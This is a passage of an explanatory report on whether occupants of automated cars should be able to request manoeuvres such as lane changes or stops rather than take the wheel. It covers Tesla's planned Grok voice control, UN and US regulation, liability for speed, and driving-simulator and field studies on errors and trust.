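For now, an FSD driver can sometimes get the car to take a different turn by switching on the indicator early. Tesla plans to let drivers give such instructions by voice. According to 凤凰网's *特斯拉正开发Grok语音控制FSD功能，未来可像与司机对话般指挥自动驾驶* (2026), a Tesla owner wrote in July 2026 that FSD would be at least twice as useful in residential areas if he could tell it which lane or driveway to use, as he would tell a human driver. Elluswamy replied, "Working on it." Musk had estimated in June that voice control was about three months away.

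The planned commands run through Grok, the AI assistant made by Musk's company xAI. Grok has gradually gained more control of the car, but up to the summer none of it involved driving. In July, the release notes in Tessie's *Version 2026.20.6.3* ruled out voice commands for any car controls other than navigation. Tesla's Summer Update then let Grok make calls, play music, adjust the climate control and open the glovebox. Electrek's (2026) item-by-item account of the update includes nothing about speed, lanes or turns.

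Musk's three months ended in late September, and it is unclear whether any drivers have the feature now. His forecasts for automated driving have often been years too early, so a delay would not be surprising. Around the beginning of September, Tesla still told drivers in notes reproduced in Tessie's *Version 2026.27.200* that FSD does not make the car autonomous and that they must remain attentive.

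Even without spoken driving commands, a driver can use Grok to change the destination. This request acts on the navigation layer, where a misheard word can send the car to the wrong place. A command to turn left at the next stop sign acts on the guidance layer and leaves much less time to notice a mistake. Researchers testing spoken driving commands have found delays and misheard words, which matter more at a junction than when setting a destination.

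### What a robotaxi passenger can ask for

Waymo passengers can end a ride early by pressing the "Pull over" button on the car's screen or using the app, and the car then looks for a safe place to stop. They can also change the destination. Neither control lets them decide exactly where or when the car stops, so both are requests in EMMI's sense.

A robotaxi passenger who dislikes being next to a lorry cannot ask for a different lane or a larger gap. They can only put up with it or ask the car to end the journey, which is a drastic response to mild unease. The car can nearly always carry out this request, though, because it can find somewhere to stop within a minute or two.

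Commercial reasons probably explain the short list. The company is responsible for how the car drives and has to get it to the next customer, so it gains little from letting passengers adjust the following distance. Private Level 4 cars may be different, since their owners will have bought them and will ride in them every day. The Chinese report on voice control mentions robotaxis as a possible later use, where passengers could add stops, change the route or name the building where they want to get out. These requests would still be about the route, and the car would choose the manoeuvres.

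### Must the wheel give way?

EMMI's steering wheel does not move however hard the user pushes it, which UN Regulation No. 157 does not allow at Level 3. The driver's steering has to override the automation once it exceeds a "reasonable threshold" that prevents accidental overrides. The manufacturer defines this threshold as a force and a duration, and has to vary it depending on whether the driver appears attentive.

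Braking harder than the car is already braking overrides its speed control. The accelerator may also override it, but only if the system still meets the regulation's other requirements. However, if the car detects that the driver's steering, braking or accelerating is about to cause a collision, it may weaken or ignore that input.

A wheel that never gives way therefore fails the test, but one that gives way only to a strong push might pass. A manufacturer could treat a light push as a request and a harder one as an override, but both would have to fit within a comfortable range of force. In EMMI's design, a lane request starts at 6.5 newton metres. If the override started at 50 newtons at the rim, the limit that Regulation No. 79 sets for steering assistance, it would take about 9.3 newton metres on a 37-centimetre wheel. That leaves less than 3 newton metres between asking for a lane change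 and steering into the lane. Users could learn the difference when calm, but would probably push hard enough to override if frightened. The variable threshold could help if the car required more force from a user who had not been looking at the road.

Requests through the pedals would work even less well. Under Regulation No. 157, any input on the accelerator or brake above a threshold for accidental contact must immediately start a transition demand, the regulation's term for a takeover request. A Level 3 user who pressed EMMI's accelerator lightly to go 5 km/h faster would therefore be asked to take over driving. The rule makes sense if users press a pedal only when they want to drive, but it doesn't allow for users who press it for another reason.

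EMMI's stick avoids both problems because it is not a steering or pedal control and nobody could mistake it for one. Buttons would avoid them too. At Level 3, the regulation therefore favours the design that fewer than half of EMMI's participants preferred. A stick also leaves the wheel and pedals free for overriding, so the car can accept requests and still comply with the regulation. However, an alarmed user could still grab the wheel.

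### The UN's new regulation

Regulation No. 157 covers only systems that keep to a lane or change lanes on certain roads. In June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations approved broader rules for automated driving at Level 3 and above. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) calls them the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems.

The UN Regulation and the Global Technical Regulation (GTR) on automated driving systems have similar technical content but different legal force. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a post by lawyers at Covington, explains that a UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, such as EU members and Japan, and that these countries recognise each other's approvals. A GTR is a template for a wider group that includes the United States and China, and each country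 decides whether to use it.

The binding version is not in force yet. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July 2026, gives countries six months to object to the draft. Unless more than a fifth of them do, it will count as adopted and enter into force as Regulation No. 185 at the end of January 2027. UN News reported that the rules would take effect sooner, in about a month.

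Its approach to user controls is nearly the opposite of Regulation No. 157's. The Covington lawyers write that manufacturers must guard against foreseeable misuse, for example by having the system switch off the manual controls while it is driving. On this reading, a wheel that does not respond to the user would count as a safety feature. Their post is only a summary, and it wrongly lists Regulation No. 157, which covers Level 3, among the rules for lower-level driver assistance. Still, it is good evidence that the drafters regard a sudden grab at the wheel as a hazard to prevent.

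UN News adds that the forum amended about 90 existing regulations so that they also work for vehicles without traditional driver controls. A Level 4 car with a locked steering wheel, or no steering wheel, should therefore be able to get approval. More changes are likely, as GlobalAutoRegs reports that the UN working party behind the new regulation wants to extend the drafting group's mandate by three years to deal with further items after June 2026.

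In principle, the rules are compatible with passenger requests. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes the active system as performing all tactical and operational driving functions. In Michon's terms, the car therefore chooses and carries out the manoeuvres. A passenger's wish for another lane can influence that choice as long as the car makes the final decision, which is also EMMI's condition.

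The manufacturer would have to show that this influence does no harm. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the rules rely less on fixed tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case (a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough) and monitoring after the cars are on the road. There is no standard test for a request, so a manufacturer that offers a "more space" button would have to argue, for example, that a burst of requests in dense traffic does not make the car weave.

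### Cars without a wheel in the United States

American law has no equivalent of the override rule for automated cars. Federal vehicle safety standards deal mainly with equipment and were written for cars with human drivers. The car brake standard, for example, requires a foot control. Manufacturers that leave out the pedals have needed an exemption, and the ordinary kind covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year.

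NHTSA has been loosening these assumptions. In 2022 it rewrote its crash-protection standards to allow for vehicles without a steering wheel. In August 2025 it granted an exemption to Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, whose vehicles have no steering wheel or pedals, and the following month it announced plans to revise several more standards. These changes concern whether a vehicle without controls can be legal. The standards do not address whether its passengers should have some other influence over it.

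The new global regulation could fill part of that gap because, as NHTSA points out in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), it covers the safety of interactions between the user and the system. But the United States would have to adopt the regulation through its own rulemaking, and may adopt only parts of it. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents the car industry, supports the regulation but objects that several requirements are too vague or too absolute for American law, under which manufacturers certify their own vehicles against measurable standards.

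### Who answers for a requested speed?

One of those objections is to the rule that the system "shall comply with traffic rules". The Alliance accepts this as a design aim but argues that regulators cannot turn American traffic laws into a single measurable federal standard, because the laws differ from state to state and often call for judgement.

Under this rule, the car has to refuse if a passenger asks for 60 km/h in a 50 zone. Regulation No. 157 already requires Level 3 systems to obey traffic rules, so in countries that apply these regulations, cars largely cannot comply in the six situations where Terken and Pfleging's users want them to break a rule. The Electrek writer who misses his speed setting thinks nobody wants a robot doing exactly 50 while everyone else is doing 60, but that is roughly what the rules require at Level 3 and above.

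At Level 2, a car can follow the driver's wish because the driver is responsible for the outcome. In the release notes for the speed profiles, Tesla warns that FSD's chosen speed may differ from the limit and that "the driver is responsible for controlling the vehicle speed at all times." Police in Colorado took the same view. According to TechRadar's *'I wasn’t driving. I had Autopilot on'*, a Tesla driver they stopped for speeding blamed the automation, and they used the case to warn other motorists.

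Holding drivers liable for speeding was easier to defend when they set the speed themselves. Since version 14, Tesla's software has chosen how far a car in the Standard profile may exceed the limit, but the driver still gets any ticket. The Electrek writer accepts that he is responsible for the car, but argues that Tesla should therefore let him set the speed. Tesla could answer that he can brake, which is legally sufficient. But he would still have to take over to control precisely a speed he is liable for.

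Liability for a crash is less one-sided than liability for a ticket. In August 2025, a Miami jury held Tesla one third responsible for a fatal crash in 2019 and the driver two thirds, even though the driver had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the speed set by Autopilot, Tesla's older system. If a manufacturer can share the blame when a driver overrides the car's speed, it will find it hard to escape all blame when its software grants a driver's request for that speed.

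When the user is no longer the driver, responsibility moves to the company. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 gives the person in the driving seat immunity from prosecution for how an authorised car drives itself, and makes a company answerable to the regulator instead. The government plans to bring the Act fully into force in 2027. Since July 2026, police in California have been able to send the manufacturer a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. The manufacturer therefore has good reason to refuse any request that might lead to a notice, such as going slightly faster to match the rest of the traffic.

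## Is a request safer than taking the wheel?

A request is safer than an override when the car's assessment of the traffic is more accurate than the user's, and more dangerous when it is less accurate. Both situations occur, so the comparison depends on how often each assessment is wrong and how much harm the errors cause.

### Who is wrong?

Suppose the user beside the lorry wants to move one lane to the left. Both the user and the car may be right or wrong about whether this is safe and worth doing. Being right here means having a correct picture of what the manoeuvre depends on, such as the lorry's path and the traffic in the next lane.

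| | The car is right | The car is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The user is right | Request: the car moves over. Override: the user moves over, if they steer well. | Request: the car may refuse, or act too late. Override: the user can prevent a crash. |
| The user is wrong | Request: the car refuses. Override: the user can cause a crash. | Either can end in a crash. |

When the user and the automation both judge the situation correctly, a request is slightly safer than taking the wheel, because someone who has been reading may steer badly even towards an empty lane. The advantage is much larger when only the user is wrong. If they have not noticed a car coming up from behind, the automation can refuse the request, which might have prevented the 2018 Waymo crash.

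When only the car is wrong, the check can fail, because the system that misjudged the scene also evaluates the request. A car that mistakes a shadow for a vehicle in the next lane will refuse to move there. If the car has instead missed a lorry that the user wants to avoid, it can still agree to move left without knowing why, as long as it sees that the left lane is free. But it will treat the request as a matter of comfort and take its usual time, and it could refuse if a rule required a reason for every lane change.

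Suppose that in 1,000 moments when users want to step in, the user is wrong 100 times and the car 10 times, including 4 times when both are wrong. Then only the user is wrong 96 times, and only the car 6 times. Requests would protect people in the 96 cases and could fail them in the 6. The difference between these two numbers is always the user's errors minus the car's, however often both are wrong together. If both kinds of mistake do equal harm, requests are therefore safer whenever the user is wrong more often than the car. With these invented numbers, a mistake by the car would have to do 16 times as much harm as one by the user for requests and taking the wheel to be equally safe.

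The relevant error rates are those at the moments when users want to step in, which a crash rate per mile does not measure. Someone watching the road mostly reaches for the brake when something looks wrong, so the car will be wrong in an unusually large share of those moments. When a passenger looks up from a magazine and is uneasy about a nearby lorry, the car is probably driving correctly.

Requests may be safer because a person who has been reading makes mistakes far more often than any car reliable enough to let them read. An override, however, still works if the manufacturer underestimated how often a new car makes mistakes, which nobody knows exactly until many people have ridden in it.

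### A car that did not stop for a train

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) has produced clear examples of the second problem. Electrek's *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much* (2026) describes a case from August 2026, when the car journalist Lei Xing was using the newest version, 14.3.7. His Tesla approached a railway crossing at 9 mph while the lights were flashing and the train was sounding its horn. The car slowed but then tried to cross just as the train was coming, and Xing braked.

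If Xing could only have asked the car to stop, the result would have depended on how the car handled the request. A check against the car's own view of the scene would have found no reason to stop, since the car was about to cross. Even a car that granted every braking request could have lost time. At 9 mph it covers 4 metres a second, so with the 1.5-second hold from EMMI's first design it would have rolled 6 metres, more than its own length, before braking. It would then have needed only 1.6 metres to stop at 5 metres per second squared.

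Other Teslas have also failed at railway crossings. In March, Electrek reported on one that drove through lowered barriers in West Covina, California, and braked only after the impact. NBC News has collected more than 40 accounts of such failures. Bloomberg Law's *NHTSA Raises Issue of Tesla FSD Failing at Rail Crossings* (2025) reports that the road-safety agency had raised the problem with Tesla by September 2025, eleven months before Xing had to brake.

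These accounts show that a car on public roads can miss a danger that is obvious to its driver. They are weak evidence of how often this happens, because drivers don't post videos of the crossings their cars handle properly. FSD also relies on a driver who is watching and can brake, but a company seeking approval for a Level 4 car could not rely on one.

### How drivers coped when the car failed

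An override helps only if the user notices the car's mistake in time. Pfromm tested this with a real car for a doctoral dissertation at TU Darmstadt, *Menschbezogener Umgang mit Systemstörungen bei teilautomatisierter manöverbasierter Fahrzeugführung* (2016). On a 1.9-kilometre airfield circuit, 77 people averaging about 40 years old used the indicator stalk to order turns and lane changes, which a converted VW Passat carried out. The system was equivalent to Level 2. Drivers were told that it was still being tested and that they had to supervise it, but not that it would fail.

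Each driver then experienced three of four staged failures. The reaction times below run from the start of the failure until the driver gripped the wheel or put a foot on the brake.

| What the car did | Time before it became a problem | Drivers who took over | Average reaction time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored a red light | 2.2 s to start braking at full force | 100% | 1.7 s |
| Failed to steer into a bend | About 4 s | 90% | 2.6 s |
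| Drifted off a straight road | About 6 s | 85% | 3.2 s |
| Ignored a 30 km/h sign and stayed at 50 | No immediate danger | 45% | 3.3 s |

The drivers reacted fastest when they had the least time, but not necessarily fast enough to stop. Their reaction times at the red light had a standard deviation of 0.54 seconds, so if the times followed a normal distribution, about 18% of drivers reacted too late to stop at the line even with full braking. A request with a 1.5-second hold would have been worse, because the average driver would have completed it a full second after the last chance to stop.

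The missed speed limit reveals more about supervision. Although 89% of drivers said they had seen the sign, only a third recognised that the car had failed to respond to it. Of the 26 who did nothing, 12 said they had trusted the system, which was the most common explanation, and ten had noticed nothing.

This was partly because the drivers misunderstood their job, though they rated their understanding of it above 6.5 out of 7. When Pfromm asked them to list their tasks, most named choosing manoeuvres, but no more than 12% named watching the system or the surroundings. Giving the car commands evidently did not make them feel responsible for what it did without a command. Pfromm suggests involving drivers in these tasks too, for example by having them confirm each speed limit the car detects.

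A dashboard message asking the driver to take over raised the share of drivers who intervened in the speed limit failure from 34% to 89%, but made no significant difference in the other failures. At the red light, only 10% of drivers recognised the message, presumably because they were busy braking. A car that fails to detect a red light also cannot send such a message.

Pfromm compared the system with a mode in which people drove themselves and the car stepped in only in emergencies. Situation awareness was slightly lower with the automation (24.3 against 26.1 on a scale from −14 to 46). The study can't show whether choosing manoeuvres made people better or worse at catching failures, because that would take a third group who supervised the same automation without giving it commands.

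The results somewhat weaken the case for overrides in Level 4 cars. These drivers had been told to supervise and had nothing else to do, yet some still let the car leave the road. Someone watching a film in a Level 4 car would catch fewer mistakes, so an override would prevent fewer crashes than the table of four cases suggests.

### Comparing crashes directly

Three experiments come close to testing whether people have fewer crashes or near-crashes with requests than with overrides, but none of them shows this. Wiegand and colleagues had the same people make requests and take over, but compared their workload, enjoyment and journey time. George and colleagues measured how close people came to a crash after the automation made a mistake, but their participants steered by hand in both conditions. EMMI's simulated car made no mistakes, so EMMI's final study had no case in which only the car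 was wrong.

The designers of an experiment on this question could easily get whichever answer they wanted. Requests would look safer if vehicles were hidden from the user but not from the car, and taking the wheel would look safer if the car failed to detect an obstacle in plain view. A fair test would need both kinds of mistake, in proportions taken from real driving, and participants who had been absorbed in something else. Without those proportions, the experiment could still measure how much harm each kind of mistake does, which is half of what the comparison needs.

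### Who is driving now?

The car keeps driving itself whatever the user requests, but an override may give the user all, part or none of the driving, depending on the car. Kim's (2024) dissertation at Delft University of Technology, *Designing Human-Machine Interaction for Trustworthy Automated Vehicles*, shows how little drivers agree about how much they take over. In an online survey, respondents said who would be doing what after a driver had braked, steered or accelerated. Each question about Level 3 received roughly 800 answers.

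| After the driver has... | Driver now steers | Driver now controls the speed | Driver now keeps the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braked | 52% | 83% | 74% |
| Steered | 85% | 43% | 43% |
| Accelerated | 41% | 82% | 67% |
| Answered a takeover request | 94% | 93% | 93% |

Respondents agreed only about takeover requests. After braking, half thought they would have to steer and half thought the car would. If the car stops steering then, those who expected it to steer are in danger, and about a third of respondents said they would not keep their hands on the wheel. Few chose "I don't know", so many respondents were probably wrong without realising it.

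Comparing actual cars does not settle the question either. Kim compared the Level 2 systems of nine brands. Braking switched off cruise control in all nine, but steering assistance in only five. Turning the wheel switched off steering assistance in about half of the brands and left it running in the others. A driver who learns the rules in one car may therefore apply the wrong ones in another.

This favours requests only by inference, because the survey was not about them. The advantage also shrinks if a car accepts both requests and takeovers through the steering wheel, which adds a new source of confusion. EMMI's participants reported more mode confusion with indirect guidance than without it, although the researchers did not test the difference.

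One reply is that informing drivers well prevents most mode confusion. fka's *Level 2 hands-off* (2023), a series of studies for the German car industry association, found that letting drivers take their hands off the wheel at Level 2 did not increase mode confusion if they had learned about their role and the system beforehand. The industry had an interest in that result, and hands-free driving is a simpler change than a wheel that steers only some of the time. The studies also found that drivers who misread the car's signals could fail to intervene successfully, which is a reason to use few signals.

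### Would people ask for risky driving?

Users might use requests to make an automated car drive as aggressively as they do, or more so, but some evidence suggests that most people want it to drive less aggressively. Shah, Weber and Luedtke (2026), in *Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles*, had 14 people drive on a simulated motorway, then ride in an automated car and adjust its driving on a screen until it felt comfortable. On average, the automated car drove more slowly and smoothly than they had, kept larger gaps and stayed closer to the centre of its lane.

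Participants may not have chosen all of these differences. The settings covered speed, acceleration, overtaking, lane changes and following distance, but not position within the lane, so the car probably stayed closer to the centre because software steers more precisely than people do. The larger gaps and lower speeds are better evidence of what people wanted, though the range of available settings may have influenced them too. The manual drive also always came first, and only 14 people took part.

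In *Influences of Personal Driving Styles and Experienced System Characteristics*, Vasile, Seitz and colleagues (2023) had 42 Mercedes-Benz employees drive on a motorway near Stuttgart, first as they normally would and then as they would like an automated car to drive. On a scale of driving style where higher values are more aggressive, they averaged 0.38 in the first drive and 0.36 in the second, a difference that was not significant.

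The participants then rode in the passenger seat of a car that drove defensively, with a safety driver who sometimes stepped in. Those with a similar, calmer driving style found it more comfortable than the more aggressive drivers did (2.26 against 1.83, where 3 was the best rating), but no safer. Nobody rode in a car that drove aggressively, so this doesn't show that everyone prefers a car that drives as they do.

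Earlier studies summarised by Vasile and colleagues also had mixed results. Two found that both defensive and aggressive drivers preferred a defensive car, and another found that people preferred their own driving style. In a fourth, people wanted more defensive driving in every situation except lane changes, where they wanted the car to be more assertive. This exception is relevant because lane changes are one of the main things users can request.

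Lane choice also caused a lot of discontent on the motorway near Stuttgart. Among the situations that divided people who liked the car's style from those who would have chosen another, it received the lowest comfort ratings, 0.21 from the first group and −1.21 from the second. Some wanted to move left to go faster, but others wanted to move right because German drivers have to keep right. Passengers who ask for another lane can therefore be asking the car to follow the rules.

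Users can also ask for something illegal without knowing it, and probably often do. Most of the Mercedes employees did not know when they were allowed to overtake on the right, and many thought a thick lane marking always permitted it. An automated car programmed with the rule can reject such a request.

The car's check on a request does not remove all of the risk. A car normally chooses the manoeuvre it considers best, so a request moves it to one it considers merely acceptable. Unless the user knows something the car doesn't, this can make the drive slightly less safe but not safer, and a passenger who keeps asking for lane changes adds a small risk each time. A user's general preference for calm driving reduces this risk only if it holds when they are in a hurry.

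### Attention and misplaced trust

At Level 3, the user has to be ready to drive again, so a control that takes their eyes off the road for longer, or makes them too confident, could do harm. In the Darmstadt test, drivers looked more at scenery unrelated to driving when the automation was on, which is a mild warning about attention. In a bend, fixations (brief pauses of the eye on one spot) on such scenery rose from 0.9 to 3.1 per five seconds. But fixations on the road fell significantly only where the road narrowed, from 36.5 to 33.1, so drivers were still looking mostly at the traffic.

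fka found that drivers of hands-free Level 2 cars watched the road as much as drivers who had to hold the wheel, or more. The hands-free cars used cameras to check where the driver was looking. A Level 3 car could use the same technology to keep a request from becoming a distraction, for example by accepting it only through a control that users can find by touch. At Level 4, nobody has to watch the road, and the problem largely disappears.

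Trust is harder to correct, because a user who asks to move away from a lorry and feels the car do so may conclude that the car had noticed the lorry, when it may only have checked that the next lane was free. A granted request is therefore weak evidence that the car understands the danger, though it may feel strong. EMMI's participants did not trust the car significantly more when they could make requests, but their car had noticed everything.

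People also come to trust automated cars when they have no control over them. In the Mercedes study, average trust in automated systems rose from 3.47 to 3.64 after a single uneventful ride. Requests are therefore at most one of several sources of misplaced trust.

Experiencing failures may have the opposite effect. After three staged failures, Pfromm's drivers found the car less predictable, and their average acceptance fell only slightly, from 5.2 to 4.8 out of 7. They also scored higher on awareness of the car's mode. A demonstration in a safe place, where the car refuses one request and fails to detect an obstacle, might give new owners a more accurate idea of the system than an hour of perfect driving.

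### How to make requests safer

#### A stop that the car always grants

When a car misjudges a scene, the simplest remedy is a stop request that does not depend on the car's view of that scene. A "pull over" button is not enough, because the car then looks for a suitable place to stop and might drive across a railway line to reach it. In July 2025, a Tesla robotaxi in Austin tried to cross railway tracks as a locomotive approached. The passenger wrote on X that the company's safety observer had to stop it (Fortune, 2025). Without an observer, the passenger would have needed a button that made the car brake at once.

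Always granting a request to stop is risky when the user is wrong, for instance if they panic about a lorry on a motorway with another vehicle close behind. The risk depends mainly on how hard the car brakes. Suppose both vehicles are travelling at 110 km/h and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react. If the car brakes at 8 m/s² and the driver behind can brake no harder, that driver needs a gap of about 46 metres to avoid a collision. If the car brakes at 3 m/s² and the driver behind brakes at 6 m/s², a gap of about 7 metres is enough. Granting moderate braking therefore adds little risk. It would also have stopped Xing's car from 9 mph within 3 metres.

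Stopping is the wrong thing to do in some places. In April 2026, a Tesla with FSD on drove through the lowered barriers of a railway crossing in Texas. Electrek (2026) reported that the driver pressed the accelerator to get clear, and the train passed less than two seconds later. A guaranteed stop could have left him on the tracks. The car would need an exception for railway lines, preferably based on a map, because it could not rely on the cameras that missed the crossing.

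The car can also learn from a request that it has no reason to grant. Suppose the chance that it has missed a hazard at any given moment is 1 in 1,000, and that users ask it to brake in 80% of such moments but in only 2% of all others. A request to brake then raises the chance of a missed hazard to about 4%, some 40 times the original figure. That is too low to justify a swerve but high enough to justify slowing down. A car that refuses a lane change could therefore still slow down while it checks again.

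#### Limits on what users may ask

Manufacturers can rule out requests that offer little benefit at high risk, such as following closer than the legal minimum or accelerating hard in dense traffic. They can also limit how often a car changes lanes on request. These limits reduce safety little when the user is wrong, but they can block a useful request when the car is wrong. The Texas driver's acceleration would have violated almost any of them.

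Strict limits also reduce users' influence, which requests were meant to provide. If the car refuses most requests, some Level 3 users will take the wheel instead. A better limit would let the car offer the nearest safe alternative, such as a smaller increase in speed.

#### An override that depends on the level

At Level 3, the argument for keeping the override is strong. The user must be available to drive, the car can reach its limits, and Regulation No. 157 requires the override. Requests can then cover comfort, so users need the wheel less often.

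At Level 4, the car must be able to get itself to safety, and the user may be asleep. An override can therefore give control to someone who is unlikely to understand the traffic. Supporters of a wheel at Level 4 can point out that the robotaxi in Austin was also supposed to cope. But that car had a company employee on board to catch its mistakes, and a passenger looking at a phone could not have done that job.

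Manufacturers could also remove the steering override at Level 4 but still let the user brake. A sleepy user who steers can move the car into a lane they haven't checked, whereas braking keeps the car in its lane, where the main danger is a driver following too closely. Limiting the user's braking to a moderate force would reduce that danger, and the car could still brake harder when it detects a reason to.
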